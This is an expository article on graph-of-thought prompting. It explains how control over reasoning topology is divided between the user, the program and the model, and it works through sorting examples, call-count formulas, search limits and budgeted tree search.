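# Who controls the reasoning structure in graph-of-thought prompting: the user or the model

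## What a reasoning graph is and which parts of it someone must decide

A large language model is a program that continues text, returning a reply to each prompt it is sent. Graph-of-thought prompting gets such a model to solve a problem in pieces. A program around the model breaks the task up, sends a prompt for each piece, copies some of the replies into later prompts, and finishes with a single answer. This process can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each piece of text and an arrow from each text to the ones the model wrote with it as input. Researchers call the pieces of text thoughts and the pattern of arrows a reasoning topology. The method generalises the earlier methods of chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts prompting. The best-known system of this kind comes from *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023).

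The user can decide what the graph looks like, or the model can decide while it works. Here, "the user" means the person who writes the prompts and the program around the model, not the developer who trained it. Most systems divide the decisions between the user and the model, in quite different ways.

### One list, sorted four ways

*Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026) gives the example of sorting the digits 1 6 4 0 3 4 6 7 into ascending order, which produces 0 1 3 4 4 6 6 7. A list this short doesn't need a graph. Sorting became a standard illustration because anyone can check the answer, and because the models of 2023 tended to lose or invent repeated digits in long lists.

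In direct prompting, the user sends the list with an instruction to sort it, and the model replies with a sorted list without any intermediate steps.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) elicits these steps by including a few worked examples in the prompt, with their steps written out. For the list above, the model might first count one 0, one 1, one 3, two 4s, two 6s and one 7, and then write out the digits from that tally. The whole chain usually arrives in a single reply, and nobody has specified where one step ends and the next begins.

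A tree allows alternatives. In *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a program asks the model for several possible next steps, obtains a rating for each, and continues only from the promising ones. For sorting, the version that Fricke and colleagues describe asks for several complete attempts, counts the mistakes in each, and asks for several corrections of the best one. Suppose the first three attempts are 0 1 3 4 6 7, 0 1 3 4 6 6 7, and 0 1 3 4 4 4 6 7. The first is missing a 4 and a 6, the second is missing only a 4, and the third has an extra 4 and is missing a 6. The program keeps the second and asks for three corrected versions, one of which may restore the missing 4.

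In a graph, the pieces can be recombined. The program splits the list into 1 6 4 0 and 3 4 6 7 and has the model sort each half in a separate prompt, which gives 0 1 4 6 and 3 4 6 7 (the second half was already in order). It then prompts the model to merge the two sorted halves.

### Nodes, edges and what merging adds

The graph is a pair, G = (V, E). V is the set of nodes, one for each thought. Depending on the task, a thought may be a list of numbers, a paragraph, a plan or a block of code. E ⊆ V × V is the set of directed edges, each an ordered pair of nodes. Besta and colleagues include the edge (t₁, t₂) when the program explicitly told the model to use thought t₁ in producing thought t₂.

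The original list is x, its halves are y and z, the sorted halves are y′ and z′, and the merged answer is w. The vertices are then V = {x, y, z, y′, z′, w}, and the edges are E = {(x, y), (x, z), (y, y′), (z, z′), (y′, w), (z′, w)}. The graph branches at x, where two edges leave, and merges at w, where two edges enter. Researchers in the field call this merging "aggregation".

An edge in this sense describes a prompt, so the edge (z′, w) would exist even if the model ignored z′ and made up half of the final list. Fricke and colleagues therefore define an edge as linking a thought to another it *may* have influenced.

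Authors also differ over how to draw a revision. *Graph of Thoughts* formally represents a refined thought with a loop, an edge from the node to itself. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, a later survey by an overlapping group (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a rewritten paragraph, drawn as a new node with an edge from the old version. The second convention makes it easier to see what changed, since both versions stay in the graph. It also avoids cycles, which some later systems prohibit so that every line of reasoning ends.

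A tree cannot contain w, because every thought in a tree continues from exactly one earlier thought. A branch that holds the sorted left half therefore cannot merge with a branch that holds the sorted right half. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the sorting task to make the same point. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) describes another drawback of doing without merging. If one line of reasoning runs from A through B to D and another from A through C to D, a tree has to hold D twice, while a graph holds it once with both lines leading into it.

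Besta and colleagues measure the difference in two ways. Latency is the number of hops from the start to the final thought. Volume is the number of earlier thoughts that have a path to it and so could have contributed to it. In the split-and-merge graph, w has a latency of 3 and a volume of 5, since all the other nodes lead to it. In the tree example, the repaired list has a latency of 2 and a volume of only 2, because only the original list and the attempt that the program kept lead to it. The other two attempts contributed nothing to its text. The last thought in a chain of six would also have a volume of 5, but its latency would be 5.

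The pattern holds for larger cases. With about N thoughts, a single chain has latency N and volume N. A tree in which every thought has k successors reduces both to about logₖ N. Joining the tree at its leaves to a mirror image of itself, so that all the branches merge again, keeps latency at about logₖ N but returns volume to N. The calculation assumes that each thought takes the same time and that all the schemes have the same total budget. It covers what can reach the final answer, not whether the model makes good use of it.

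### The plan and the record

In this literature, "graph" can mean either the plan of steps or the record of the thoughts those steps produced. The plan, usually called the graph of operations, might be to split, sort, score, keep the best, and merge. Questions of control become confusing when writers don't distinguish the two.

Suppose the user wants three versions of each sorted half and three versions of the merged list, with a few lines of code choosing the best each time. The plan then has ten operations: one split; a sort, a score and a keep-the-best for each half; and a merge, a score and a keep-the-best at the end. The record has eleven thoughts besides the original list: two halves, six sorted halves and three merged lists. The two graphs differ in size and shape because one sort operation yields three thoughts, while a score operation only attaches a number to an existing thought.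 Four of the six sorted halves are dead ends in the record because the program never passed them on to the merge.

If the user runs the same plan again, the same ten operations will happen in the same order, but the digits in the thoughts may differ, and a different version of the left half may go forward to the merge. A fixed graph is therefore a graph of operations that the user writes before the run and that stays as written, while the thoughts can vary between runs.

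The Graph of Thoughts software keeps the two graphs separate. The user writes the graph of operations once, before execution, and the program updates a "graph reasoning state" as replies come in. Fricke and colleagues call these the execution graph and the reasoning graph, and note that the first can show steps that are finished, running or still planned, whereas the second shows only what has already happened. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts*, Riesen and von Niederhäusern (2026) link the two by giving each thought a reference to the operation that made it, so that a reader can trace a bad thought to the step responsible.

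Two objects are too few when the plan itself can vary from run to run. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of systems built from many model calls: the reusable template, the graph that a particular run used, and the trace of what happened in that run, including failures, retries and costs. The template may be only a list of permitted operations, in which case a person can learn little from it about what any given run will do.

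### Eight decisions

A sorting run cannot finish until someone or something has settled each of the following.

1. Which operations exist. Splitting, sorting and merging are the minimum here; the user might add a repair step at the end. The choice also fixes how much text counts as one thought.
2. How many thoughts there will be: two halves or eight short lists, one version of each or three.
3. Which edges there are. The merge prompt could contain only the two sorted halves, or the original list as well, so that the model can compare the counts.
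4. In what order the operations run, which is the schedule. The program can sort the left half first or both halves at once, and in a tree it can explore all the alternatives at one level before going deeper, or follow one line to its end.
5. What each thought says.
6. How a thought gets its score: from code that counts mistakes, from the model's own rating, or from a person.
7. What to drop, so that nothing further builds on it. This is pruning.
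8. When to stop.

Yao and colleagues list fewer, broader decisions. They pose four questions for a tree: how to break the problem up, how to generate thoughts, how to evaluate them, and how to search. They note that the answers "can all be varied independently", so control can be divided decision by decision. For example, a user can choose the operations, let the model decide how many to use, write the scoring code, and have a person decide when to stop.

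Three published systems, Graph of Thoughts, Tree of Thoughts and Skeleton-of-Thought, divide the work between the user and the model in different ways. *Skeleton-of-Thought* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2023) aims to produce long answers faster. The model first writes an outline of very short points. The program then sends one prompt per point, all at the same time, and joins the replies. In the table, "user" means whoever wrote the prompts and the program.

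| Decision | Graph of Thoughts (sorting task) | Tree of Thoughts | Skeleton-of-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | User | User | User |
| Number of thoughts | User | User sets limits on branching and depth | Model, which the prompt asks for 3 to 10 points |
| Edges | User's plan; scores pick the version that moves on | Each thought continues one earlier thought; the model's ratings pick which | User: one expansion for each point |
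| Order | User | User picks the search method | User: all points at once |
| Text of thoughts | Model | Model | Model |
| Scoring | User's code | Model, using the user's rating prompt | None |
| Dropping | User's rule, applied to the code's scores | User's rule, applied to the model's ratings | None |
| Stopping | End of the plan | User's step limit | Last point finished |

The user and the model share control most closely in the middle column. In the breadth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, the user decides how many candidates survive each round, say five, and the model's ratings determine which ones, so neither controls pruning alone. Even in the first column, the user can leave a decision to the model. For a different task, counting keywords in a text, Besta and colleagues remark that the number of passages to cut the text into "can also be left to the LLM", though the user still decides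 the rest of the plan.

Something other than the user or the language model can also decide the graph's structure. In the system of Riesen and von Niederhäusern, the user supplies the operations for a task, such as split, sum and merge for adding up a long list. A small, separately trained network, called the controller, then chooses at each step whether to add a layer of one of those operations, remove the last layer, or stop. The surrounding program caps the depth and breadth of the graph and forbids further splitting past a certain depth, so that the pieces can still be merged into one answer. The language model writes the content of the thoughts. By contrast, *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (Pandey, Ghukasyan and colleagues, 2025) lets the language model choose the nodes, edges and stopping point within numerical limits that the user sets.

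How these decisions are split between the user and the model affects cost, because whoever sets the number of thoughts largely sets the number of model calls to pay for. It also affects reliability, because a structure the model chooses can change between runs, while a written plan stays the same. A person can check a written plan before the run starts, but can check a structure the model chooses only once the model has begun to build it.

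### Manual, semi-automatic, automatic

The usual classification, from the survey by Besta and colleagues, sorts schemes by how their topology is determined. The topology is manual if the user fixes it before the reasoning starts, automatic if the language model decides it as it reasons, and semi-automatic if the overall structure is set beforehand but the user or the model keeps some control over it during the run. Graph of Thoughts is classed as manual, Tree of Thoughts as semi-automatic and Skeleton-of-Thought as automatic.

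The three categories work as a first sorting, and their order is defensible, but a single label per scheme hides the fact that the user and the model can control different decisions. The survey labels the topology and the schedule separately. It classes Tree of Thoughts as semi-automatic in its topology and manual in its schedule, since the user picks the search method. Fricke and colleagues adapt the survey's table but keep only the topology label. The semi-automatic category is also broad enough to cover both a model whose ratings determine which branches grow and a person who steps in halfway to change the structure, which are nearly opposite answers to who is in charge.

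"Automatic" is the label most likely to mislead. In Skeleton-of-Thought, the model chooses how many points to make and what they are. The program fixes almost everything else in advance: it expands the points only one level, writes them in parallel, keeps them all, and adds no links between them. The survey also labels the schedule automatic, although the program sends the prompts out in parallel whatever the model writes. The label makes more sense given that Fricke and colleagues call the scheme fully automatic because nobody has to design a structure or write prompts for each new task. In that sense, it describes how much work the user is spared, and a scheme can spare the user all of that work while giving the model very little control over the shape of the graph.

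Yue and colleagues use two descriptors instead of one. The first is when the structure is settled, which can be before deployment, just before a particular run, or during it. The second is how far the structure may vary at that point: not at all, by selection from a larger ready-made graph, by generation of a new graph, or by editing as the run proceeds. In their scheme, an instruction such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" leaves the structure fixed, because its author wrote the branch in advance, whether or not a run takes it. The two descriptors locate the moment of choice more precisely than one label does, but they do not identify who makes the choice. For example, a trained network that appends operations and a language model that rewrites its own plan would both count as editing during the run.

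## Drawing the whole graph before the run

The earliest anyone can settle a reasoning graph is before the model sees the problem. In Graph of Thoughts, released in August 2023 by a group led from ETH Zurich, the user plans every step in advance, a program carries out the plan, and the language model only writes the thoughts.

### What the user writes

To use the system as Besta and colleagues describe it, a user has to prepare four things:

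- The graph of operations, which lists the steps, their order, and which step feeds which.
- A prompt template for each kind of step, with blanks that the program fills with the current lists. The sorting template contains an instruction and three solved examples.
- A parser, which is code that finds the usable part of a reply. The model may write "Output:" before a list or explain itself first, and the next prompt should contain only the list.
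- A scoring rule, which for sorting is a function that counts mistakes.

The user can also specify in the prompts how the model should work within a single thought. The merge prompt instructs the model to compare the first numbers of the two lists, move the smaller one to the result, repeat until one list is empty, and append what remains of the other. The model can deviate from this procedure, but the user has chosen both the step and the method.

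A module called the controller then runs the plan. In the published design, the graph of operations determines which operation comes next and when the run ends, although in principle the controller makes both choices. As it runs, the controller records completed operations and each thought's content, validity and score in the graph reasoning state, but changes to that state cannot add steps to the plan.

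SPCL's *Graph of Thoughts (GoT)* software package includes two short example programs for sorting 32 numbers. The simpler one creates an empty graph of operations and appends three steps: generate an answer, score it with an error-counting function, and compare it with the known solution. It passes this graph to the controller along with the model, the prompts, the parser and the unsorted list, then saves the resulting graph to a file. The other program loads a longer, ready-made graph that splits and merges the list. The two programs are otherwise the same except for a couple of settings, so a user can change the reasoning structure without changing the model.

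### Generate, aggregate, refine, remove

Formally, the system is a tuple (G, 𝒯, ℰ, ℛ). G is the graph of thoughts so far, 𝒯 the set of possible transformations, ℰ a function that scores a thought, and ℛ a function that returns the h highest-ranked thoughts. Each transformation takes the graph G = (V, E) and the model and produces a new graph G′ = (V′, E′), where

V′ = (V ∪ V⁺) \ V⁻ and E′ = (E ∪ E⁺) \ E⁻.

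V⁺ and E⁺ are the thoughts and edges that a transformation adds, and V⁻ and E⁻ are the ones it removes. The four transformations differ only in what these sets contain.

| Transformation | Change to the graph | In sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | From one thought v, add v₁⁺, …, vₖ⁺ and an edge from v to each | Five sorted versions of one short list |
| Aggregate | Add one thought v⁺ with edges from v₁, …, vₖ | Merge two sorted lists |
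| Refine | Add no thought, only the loop (v, v) | Repair a list that has mistakes |
| Remove | Delete the thoughts in V⁻ and the edges in E⁻ | Not needed |

Removing thoughts saves space, which matters because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The user must ensure that each deletion makes sense, for example that the thought to be deleted exists.

Scoring and keeping the best don't change the graph in this sense. "Keep the best" only applies ℛ with h = 1 to choose the thought that goes into the next prompt. The sorting plans that Besta and colleagues publish also use fewer kinds of operation than you might think from the table, because splitting, sorting and repairing are all "generate" steps with different prompts.

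### Counting the mistakes

The scoring rule for sorting compares the input a₁, …, aₙ with the model's output b₁, …, bₘ. The lengths n and m can differ because the model may drop or invent digits. The error is X + Y, where

X = Σᵢ₌₁ᵐ⁻¹ sgn(max(bᵢ − bᵢ₊₁, 0))

Y = Σᵢ₌₀⁹ | |{p : bₚ = i}| − |{q : a_q = i}| |

X counts the neighbouring pairs in the wrong order, where the first number is larger than the second. Y is the sum, over the digits 0 to 9, of the difference between how often each digit occurs in the output and in the input.

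If the model replies 0 1 3 6 4 6 7 to the earlier list, 1 6 4 0 3 4 6 7, then X = 1 because a 6 comes before the 4. One of the two 4s is missing, so Y = 1, and the error is 2.

The formula's quirks affect which attempts survive. The reply 0 1 3 4 4 6 7 7 is in perfect order but has a 7 in place of a 6. It scores 2, because the missing 6 and the extra 7 each count. The reply 7 0 1 3 4 4 6 6 has the largest number at the front but scores 1, because only one neighbouring pair is out of order. The program would keep the second reply. Other rules would penalise the second reply more. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025), a test of how well language models sort, averages the share of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order with the share of *all* pairs in the wrong order, and a 7 at the front is in the wrong order with every number after it.

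The formula needs only the original list, not the right answer, so the program can apply it during a run. Code that can count digits could also sort them, but sorting is useful here as a test case. For tasks with no simple formula, such as merging legal documents, the system asks the model for the score.

### One run, step by step

Besta and colleagues print a complete run for a list of 32 digits. The plan splits the list in two, sorts each half five times, merges the best halves ten times, and tries ten times to repair the best merged list.

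The model, GPT-3.5, split the list correctly. One of its five attempts at the left half was right, and the other four were each missing a 1. One of its five attempts at the right half was also right, and the other four were each missing a 6. The program could therefore pass two correct halves to the merge step, but all ten merges contained between one and three mistakes, and the best was missing a single 1.

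The repair step nearly failed. Only one of the ten repaired lists was correct. Another still had one mistake, and the other eight had more mistakes than the list the model was supposed to fix; one of them had ten. The explanation that came with the correct list named eleven missing digits, when only one was missing, but the code scored only the list, so this error didn't affect the score. In this run, the user's decision to ask for ten attempts and let code choose among them contributed as much to the result as the shape of the graph.

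### Counting the calls in advance

Consider a plan for 64 numbers, which splits the list into four lists of 16. The model makes five attempts to sort each list. It then merges the first list with the second, the third with the fourth, and the two results with each other, with ten attempts at each merge. Counting every attempt as one call to the model, the total is

1 (split) + 4 × 5 (sorts) + 3 × 10 (merges) = 51.

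If code does the scoring, the user knows the number of model calls before the run starts. Sorting a list by splitting it into p parts, with s attempts at sorting each part and m attempts at each merge, takes 1 + ps + (p − 1)m calls, because joining p lists in pairs always takes p − 1 merges.

The configurations in the original experiments also had repair steps. For 64 numbers, five repair attempts followed each of the first two merges and ten followed the last, which brings the total to 71 calls. Counted the same way, the plan for 32 numbers takes 31 calls and the plan for 128 numbers takes 151.

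Providers charge by the amount of text, and the lists grow longer as the merges proceed, so the number of calls gives only a rough idea of the price. The count must also include any scoring the model does. In the document-merging task, the program averages three scoring replies for each draft, so scoring a draft takes more calls than writing it.

### The original tests

Besta and colleagues tested the system in 2023 on sorting, set intersection, keyword counting and document merging, using GPT-3.5 and 100 inputs per task (50 for document merging). They compared it with direct prompting, chain-of-thought prompting and two versions of Tree of Thoughts, one with a wide, shallow tree and one with a narrower, deeper tree that was usually less expensive.

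For lists of 128 numbers, the graph's median error was about 62% lower than the wide tree's, and it cost more than 31% less to run. The graph had almost no advantage over the cheaper tree at 32 numbers, but its median error was about 61% lower at 64 and about 69% lower at 128. At 64 numbers, its median error was also about 65% lower than with chain-of-thought prompting and 83% lower than with direct prompting, though both cost far less to run.

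These results are good evidence that the plan helped GPT-3.5 sort long lists, but weaker evidence that graphs are better than trees in general. With the trees, the model worked on the whole list from the first step. The graph used merge sort, a method known for decades, so the model never had to sort more than 16 numbers from scratch. Besta and colleagues attribute the gains to breaking the task into easier subtasks and merging the answers. A user who knows a good method can give it to the model this way, but the experiment doesn't separate the value of that knowledge from the value of being able to merge.

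Fricke and colleagues found a result in the same direction when they repeated the 128-number task with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The graph averaged 12.7 mistakes and cost 5.0 cents per list, while a tree averaged 18.4 mistakes and cost 15.9 cents.

### Latency and volume

Besta and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer graphs that merge thoughts, based on latency (hops to the final thought) and volume (earlier thoughts that could have contributed to it). They compare four structures, each with about N thoughts. One, self-consistency, runs k separate chains from the same starting point and picks the best answer. The last column below gives an example with 106 thoughts and k = 4.

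| Structure | Latency | Volume | Latency and volume in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | N | N | 105 and 105 |
| k separate chains | N/k | N/k | About 26 and 26 |
| Tree, k branches per thought | logₖ N | O(logₖ N) | About 3 and 3 |
| Tree joined to its mirror image | logₖ N | N | 6 and 105 |

The notation O(logₖ N) means "at most proportional to logₖ N". In the example, the joined tree widens from 1 thought to 4, 16 and 64, then narrows through 16 and 4 back to 1. This takes 6 hops, twice as many as the widening half alone, but the formulas leave out constant factors. The total is still far fewer than 105 hops, and every thought has a path to the end.

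The assumption that every thought takes the same time doesn't hold in real runs. In the 64-number plan, the final merge produces four times as many numbers as each sort, so the last hop takes longer than the earlier ones.

The number of hops also reflects waiting time only if the program runs independent steps at the same time. Fricke and colleagues found that the same graph for sorting 128 numbers took an average of 259 seconds per list when the operations ran one after another, and 30 seconds when they ran in parallel.

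The formulas differ most from a real run on volume, because a plan that keeps only the best attempt discards most of what the model writes. The 51-call plan yields 55 thoughts, including the original list: 4 short lists, 20 sorted versions and 30 merged ones. Only 11 of them have a path to the final answer: the original list, the 4 short lists, the 4 sorted versions that the program kept, and the 2 intermediate merges that it kept. The program used the scores of another 43 to choose which thoughts to keep, but passed none of their text to later steps.

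### How a fixed graph fails

The user has to know how to divide the problem, and a plausible plan can give the wrong answer even if the model makes no mistakes. If someone wants the numbers that appear in both {1, 2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, they might halve both sets, by analogy with sorting, then compare the first halves ({1, 2} and {3, 4}) and the second halves ({3, 4} and {5, 6}) and combine the results. Both comparisons come out empty, although the right answer is {3, 4}. Besta and colleagues instead split only the second set and compare each part with the whole of the first. With the faulty plan, the error would show up only if the scoring rule compared the final result with the original sets.

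Riesen and von Niederhäusern object that a static plan may suit only inputs with strictly defined properties. The original sorting experiments support this, since they used a separate plan and a separate splitting prompt for each of the three list lengths. Cutting a list of 100 numbers into pieces of 16 would leave six full pieces and one piece of 4. The merge prompt describes its two input lists as having the same length, which would be false when the short piece was merged. The user would have to rewrite both the plan and the merge prompt.

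They also object that a fixed graph can't respond to what the model produces. In a printed set-intersection run, the program asked for ten merges and received the same correct answer ten times. In a printed keyword-counting run, the model had to count the countries named in four passages, and the plan fixed ten attempts for each. All ten attempts at the last passage were right, while none of the attempts at the first two were. A person watching the run would have moved some of the attempts from the last passage to the first two. The final tally contained two mistakes, both from the counting step, because the merges were correct but could not restore countries that the count had missed.

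A plan may have the right structure but the wrong number of attempts at each step. Fricke and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the plan for sorting 128 numbers without raising its cost. The search cut the attempts per sort from five to two, raised the attempts per merge from ten to thirteen, and added a second round of repair. The total stayed at about 110 calls, while average mistakes fell from 12.7 to 12.1. The gain is small, so the hand-picked numbers were reasonable, but they included too many attempts at sorting, which GPT-3.5 often got right, and too few at merging.

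Splitting a task gives the model more text to process, because each piece needs its own prompt with instructions and examples. The examples in the sorting prompt contain lists of 16, 32 and 64 numbers along with their sorted versions. The model therefore processes 224 digits of examples to sort 16, and repeats this for every short list. In keyword counting, Besta and colleagues found that this repeated text could become a significant overhead as they moved from four passages to eight. They reduced it by shortening the examples to match the smaller passages.

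Finally, a plan designed around one model's weakness can become outdated as models improve. Splitting lists into pieces of 16 made sense for GPT-3.5. Herbold gave seven later models lists of up to 256 items with a plain instruction to sort them and no examples. The best of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, could sort almost reliably in a single call, although all the models sometimes dropped or added items in long lists. When Riesen and von Niederhäusern asked two newer models to add up lists of as many as 48 numbers, both stayed accurate on longer lists than the older models did, but their success rate eventually fell too. The length at which splitting becomes worthwhile depends on the model, but a fixed graph keeps the length its author chose.

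### One number left to the model

Keyword counting departs from the fixed pattern in two ways. The first is a repair rule. The plan for four passages has one split, ten counts per passage, and three attempts at each of three merges, or 50 calls in total. If code finds that a merge attempt is invalid, the model gets up to three chances to repair it. Repairs to the nine merge attempts could add up to 27 calls, so the user knows in advance only that the total will be between 50 and 77. Like the retry instruction that Yue and colleagues give as an example, this rule leaves the structure fixed.

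The second departure goes further by leaving the number of passages to the model, which might treat every sentence as a passage. Part of the graph is then determined only during the run, which is how Yue and colleagues define a dynamic structure. The example text in the printed run has 13 sentences. With the same number of attempts per step, splitting it by sentence would take 1 + 130 + 36 = 167 calls before any repairs, compared with 50 for the four-passage version. The user still knows the formula but can't calculate the total until the model has split the text.

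*What makes prompts a graph* (2026), an analysis of six systems for building programs out of prompts, describes this tradeoff generally: "More dynamism means more expressiveness and less static knowledge." It calls graphs with a fixed skeleton and some parts determined during the run a "barely explored" middle ground. Sentence-by-sentence counting is a small example. The user fixes what happens to each passage and how the counts are combined, and the model decides only how many passages there are. That decision alone can more than triple the number of calls, so a user who wants to cap the cost must also limit the number of passages.

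## Limiting branching, depth and the number of nodes

A user can set several numerical limits, such as a cap on the number of passages, by writing a few integers, without knowing how to solve the problem. In Adaptive Graph of Thoughts, where the model adds thoughts and connections as it works, Pandey and colleagues allow at most three layers per graph, three thoughts per layer, and one level of nested graphs.

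### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | New thoughts generated from one thought | How many thoughts the program expands |
| Depth | Steps from the problem to the last thought | How many thoughts there are at each level |
| Thoughts kept per level | Thoughts that the next level can build on | Which thoughts those are |
| Total thoughts | Nodes in the record | Their length, content and order |
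| Nesting depth | Levels of graphs inside graphs | The size of each graph |
| Total tokens | Text the model writes | The shape of the graph |

A cap on nodes is a poor limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) unless the user also limits the length of each thought. Fifty one-line equations of 20 tokens each come to 1,000 tokens, while fifty paragraphs of 400 tokens each come to 20,000. The cap also doesn't determine what the thoughts contain or whether the program produces them level by level or one branch at a time.

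A cap on nodes also does not cover any scoring the model does. For a creative-writing task, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write five plans and then five passages based on the best plan. The model also voted five times at each step, so half of its replies were votes.

A depth limit also doesn't bound the total work when a search can backtrack. In the same group's crossword task, the model could not change words it had already filled in, so each line of reasoning had at most ten steps, one for each word in the puzzle. The search could still abandon a line and start another, so the program needed a separate limit of 100 steps. If the puzzle was unfinished by then, the program returned the most complete board it had reached.

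### How large a graph can get

If every thought has k successors and a tree has d levels below the original problem, the number of thoughts is

k + k² + … + kᵈ = k(kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1).

A tree with a branching factor of 5 and four levels has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 thoughts. A fifth level would bring the total to 3,905.

Pruning changes the arithmetic. If the program keeps only the best w thoughts at each level, with w no larger than k, the total is

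k + (d − 1)wk.

Keeping three thoughts per level gives 5 + 3 × 15 = 50 thoughts instead of 780, and a fifth level adds only 15 more. Of these limits, the number kept per level reduces the total most in a deep tree, because the total then grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

Nesting makes the number of thoughts grow exponentially again. Suppose one graph can hold at most M thoughts, the number of layers times the number of thoughts per layer. If every thought opens a graph of its own, the maximum total is M + M² at nesting depth 1 and M + M² + M³ at nesting depth 2. With the limits that Pandey and colleagues used, M is 9, so the maximum totals are 90 and 819.

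These figures exclude the extra thought the model writes to summarize a graph when it runs out of layers. Nesting depth 1 allows up to ten graphs, so these summaries raise the maximum from 90 to 100, or (M + 1)². Nesting depth 2 allows up to 91 graphs, which raises the maximum from 819 to 910.

The number of model calls is even higher. In the published algorithm, each graph takes one call per layer to propose thoughts and two more to write and answer the closing thought. Each top-level thought also needs a call to check whether it is complex enough to need its own graph, and each thought in a nested graph needs a call to answer it. With L layers per graph, the worst case at nesting depth 1 is (M + 1)(L + M + 2) calls, or 140 for the published limits. This assumes the program skips the complexity check where no further nesting is possible.

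A run can stay far below the limits. In Pandey and colleagues' printed example, which asks about the distance of a quasar, the top-level graph held five thoughts rather than the maximum of nine, and the model opened nested graphs for only two of them. The group found that its limits balanced computing time and performance satisfactorily, but did not claim they were the best values.

### How many candidates to keep

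The best-known test of a numerical limit, from May 2023, used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games and treated each intermediate equation as a thought, so every solution was three thoughts deep. At each level, the model proposed equations and then rated each resulting position three times, choosing "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" each time.

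Chain-of-thought prompting solved 4% of the games, keeping one candidate per level solved 45%, and keeping five solved 74%. Most of the gain over a chain therefore came from generating and rating alternatives at each step, even when only one was kept. Keeping four more candidates added 29 percentage points, too large a difference to attribute to chance in 100 games.

The wider search cost 74 cents per game. Sampling 100 separate chains cost 47 cents per game, and at least one chain was right in 49% of games. That comparison favours the chains because it assumes that someone can pick out the right answer.

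The same limit worked much less well with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, which solved only 19% of the games with the tree. Keeping more candidates helps only if the model has proposed a good one. The rate rose to 64% when GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 rated them, but only to 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed them and GPT-4 rated them.

### Spending a fixed budget

A user can also fix the total and let a search rule decide where to spend it. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own text. Their rule, Levin tree search, always expands the thought with the lowest value of

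g(s)/π(s),

where g(s) is the number of steps taken to reach the thought s, and π(s) is the probability of the whole path to it. A short, likely path comes first. An unlikely path gets its turn once the likelier ones have become long or improbable.

The rule comes with a guarantee. The number of thoughts generated before the search reaches an end point is at most

b_max × min g(s)/π(s),

where b_max is the branching factor and the minimum is over the end points in the sampled tree. If an end point lies three steps away and the model gives each step a probability of 0.5, then π is 0.125 and g/π is 24. With three candidates per expansion, the search generates at most 72 thoughts. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the bound falls to about 12.

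This bound is of limited use for budgeting a run because it depends on probabilities that the user doesn't know beforehand. The probability of a long thought can be tiny, since it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Any finished answer also counts as an end point, right or wrong. Pendurkar and Sharon therefore set a hard budget in their experiments, measured in thoughts, and count a thought twice if the model has to rate it as well as write it. Their method needs no separate rating, so the same budget lets it generate more thoughts.

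The experiments used four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on stacking blocks, logical deduction and sorting five numbers. The baseline was depth-first search, which follows the best-looking branch to its end before trying others. It had a budget large enough to finish every problem, but Levin tree search matched or beat it in every setting. The largest gap was in logical deduction with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 70.4% with Levin tree search and 49.0% with depth-first search. On sorting, the same model scored 47% with both methods. On the easiest block-stacking problems, accuracy stopped rising at a budget of 15 thoughts.

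A total budget does not fix the shape of the search, which can change drastically with the temperature in the search rule, a number that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities. When Pendurkar and Sharon allowed 20 seconds per problem on a harder block-stacking task, a very low temperature made the search behave like depth-first search and gave an accuracy of about 8.5%. Moderate temperatures gave 10.5% to 12%, while a high temperature spread the search so thinly that accuracy fell to about 2%.

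Budgets in tokens raise the question of what to do as the money runs out. According to Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, a search that uses its budget only as a stopping rule can go wrong in two ways: it may open new branches late and run out before finishing them, or stop early with tokens unspent. They make the search depend on the remaining share of the budget, ρ = 1 − (tokens used)/(token budget). The value of opening a new branch is

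μ + λρσ²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the scores of the existing branches, and λ is a weight that the user sets. Disagreement among the branches is a reason to try another one, but after 8,000 of 10,000 tokens it counts for only a fifth of what it did at the start.

This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark from 33.3% with an ordinary tree search to 39.3% at 10,000 tokens, and from 40.6% to 46.5% at 20,000. At 30,000 tokens the gain was only 1.3 points, and sampling complete answers and choosing the highest-rated one did slightly better than either search. The timing of branches seems to matter most when the token budget is small.

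### Stopping when the score is good enough

A score threshold could have avoided most of the ten identical merges in the set-intersection run. *DGoT* (Dynamic Graph of Thoughts; Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one instead of a fixed number of attempts. The system writes the abstract of a scientific paper from its other sections. Its graph has three stages (generate drafts, merge them, improve the result), and the model gets up to three attempts at each. As soon as an attempt passes the threshold, the program moves on. If only one draft remains after the first stage, the program skips the merge.

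The threshold comes from earlier runs of the full, fixed graph on training papers. The simplest choice is the average score at each stage. A stricter one fits a curve, the Gumbel distribution, to the best score from each set of three attempts, and sets

threshold = μ − β ln(−ln p),

where μ and β describe the curve's position and spread, and p is the share of those best scores that fall below the threshold. The user chooses p, and the score of each draft decides whether the program asks for another.

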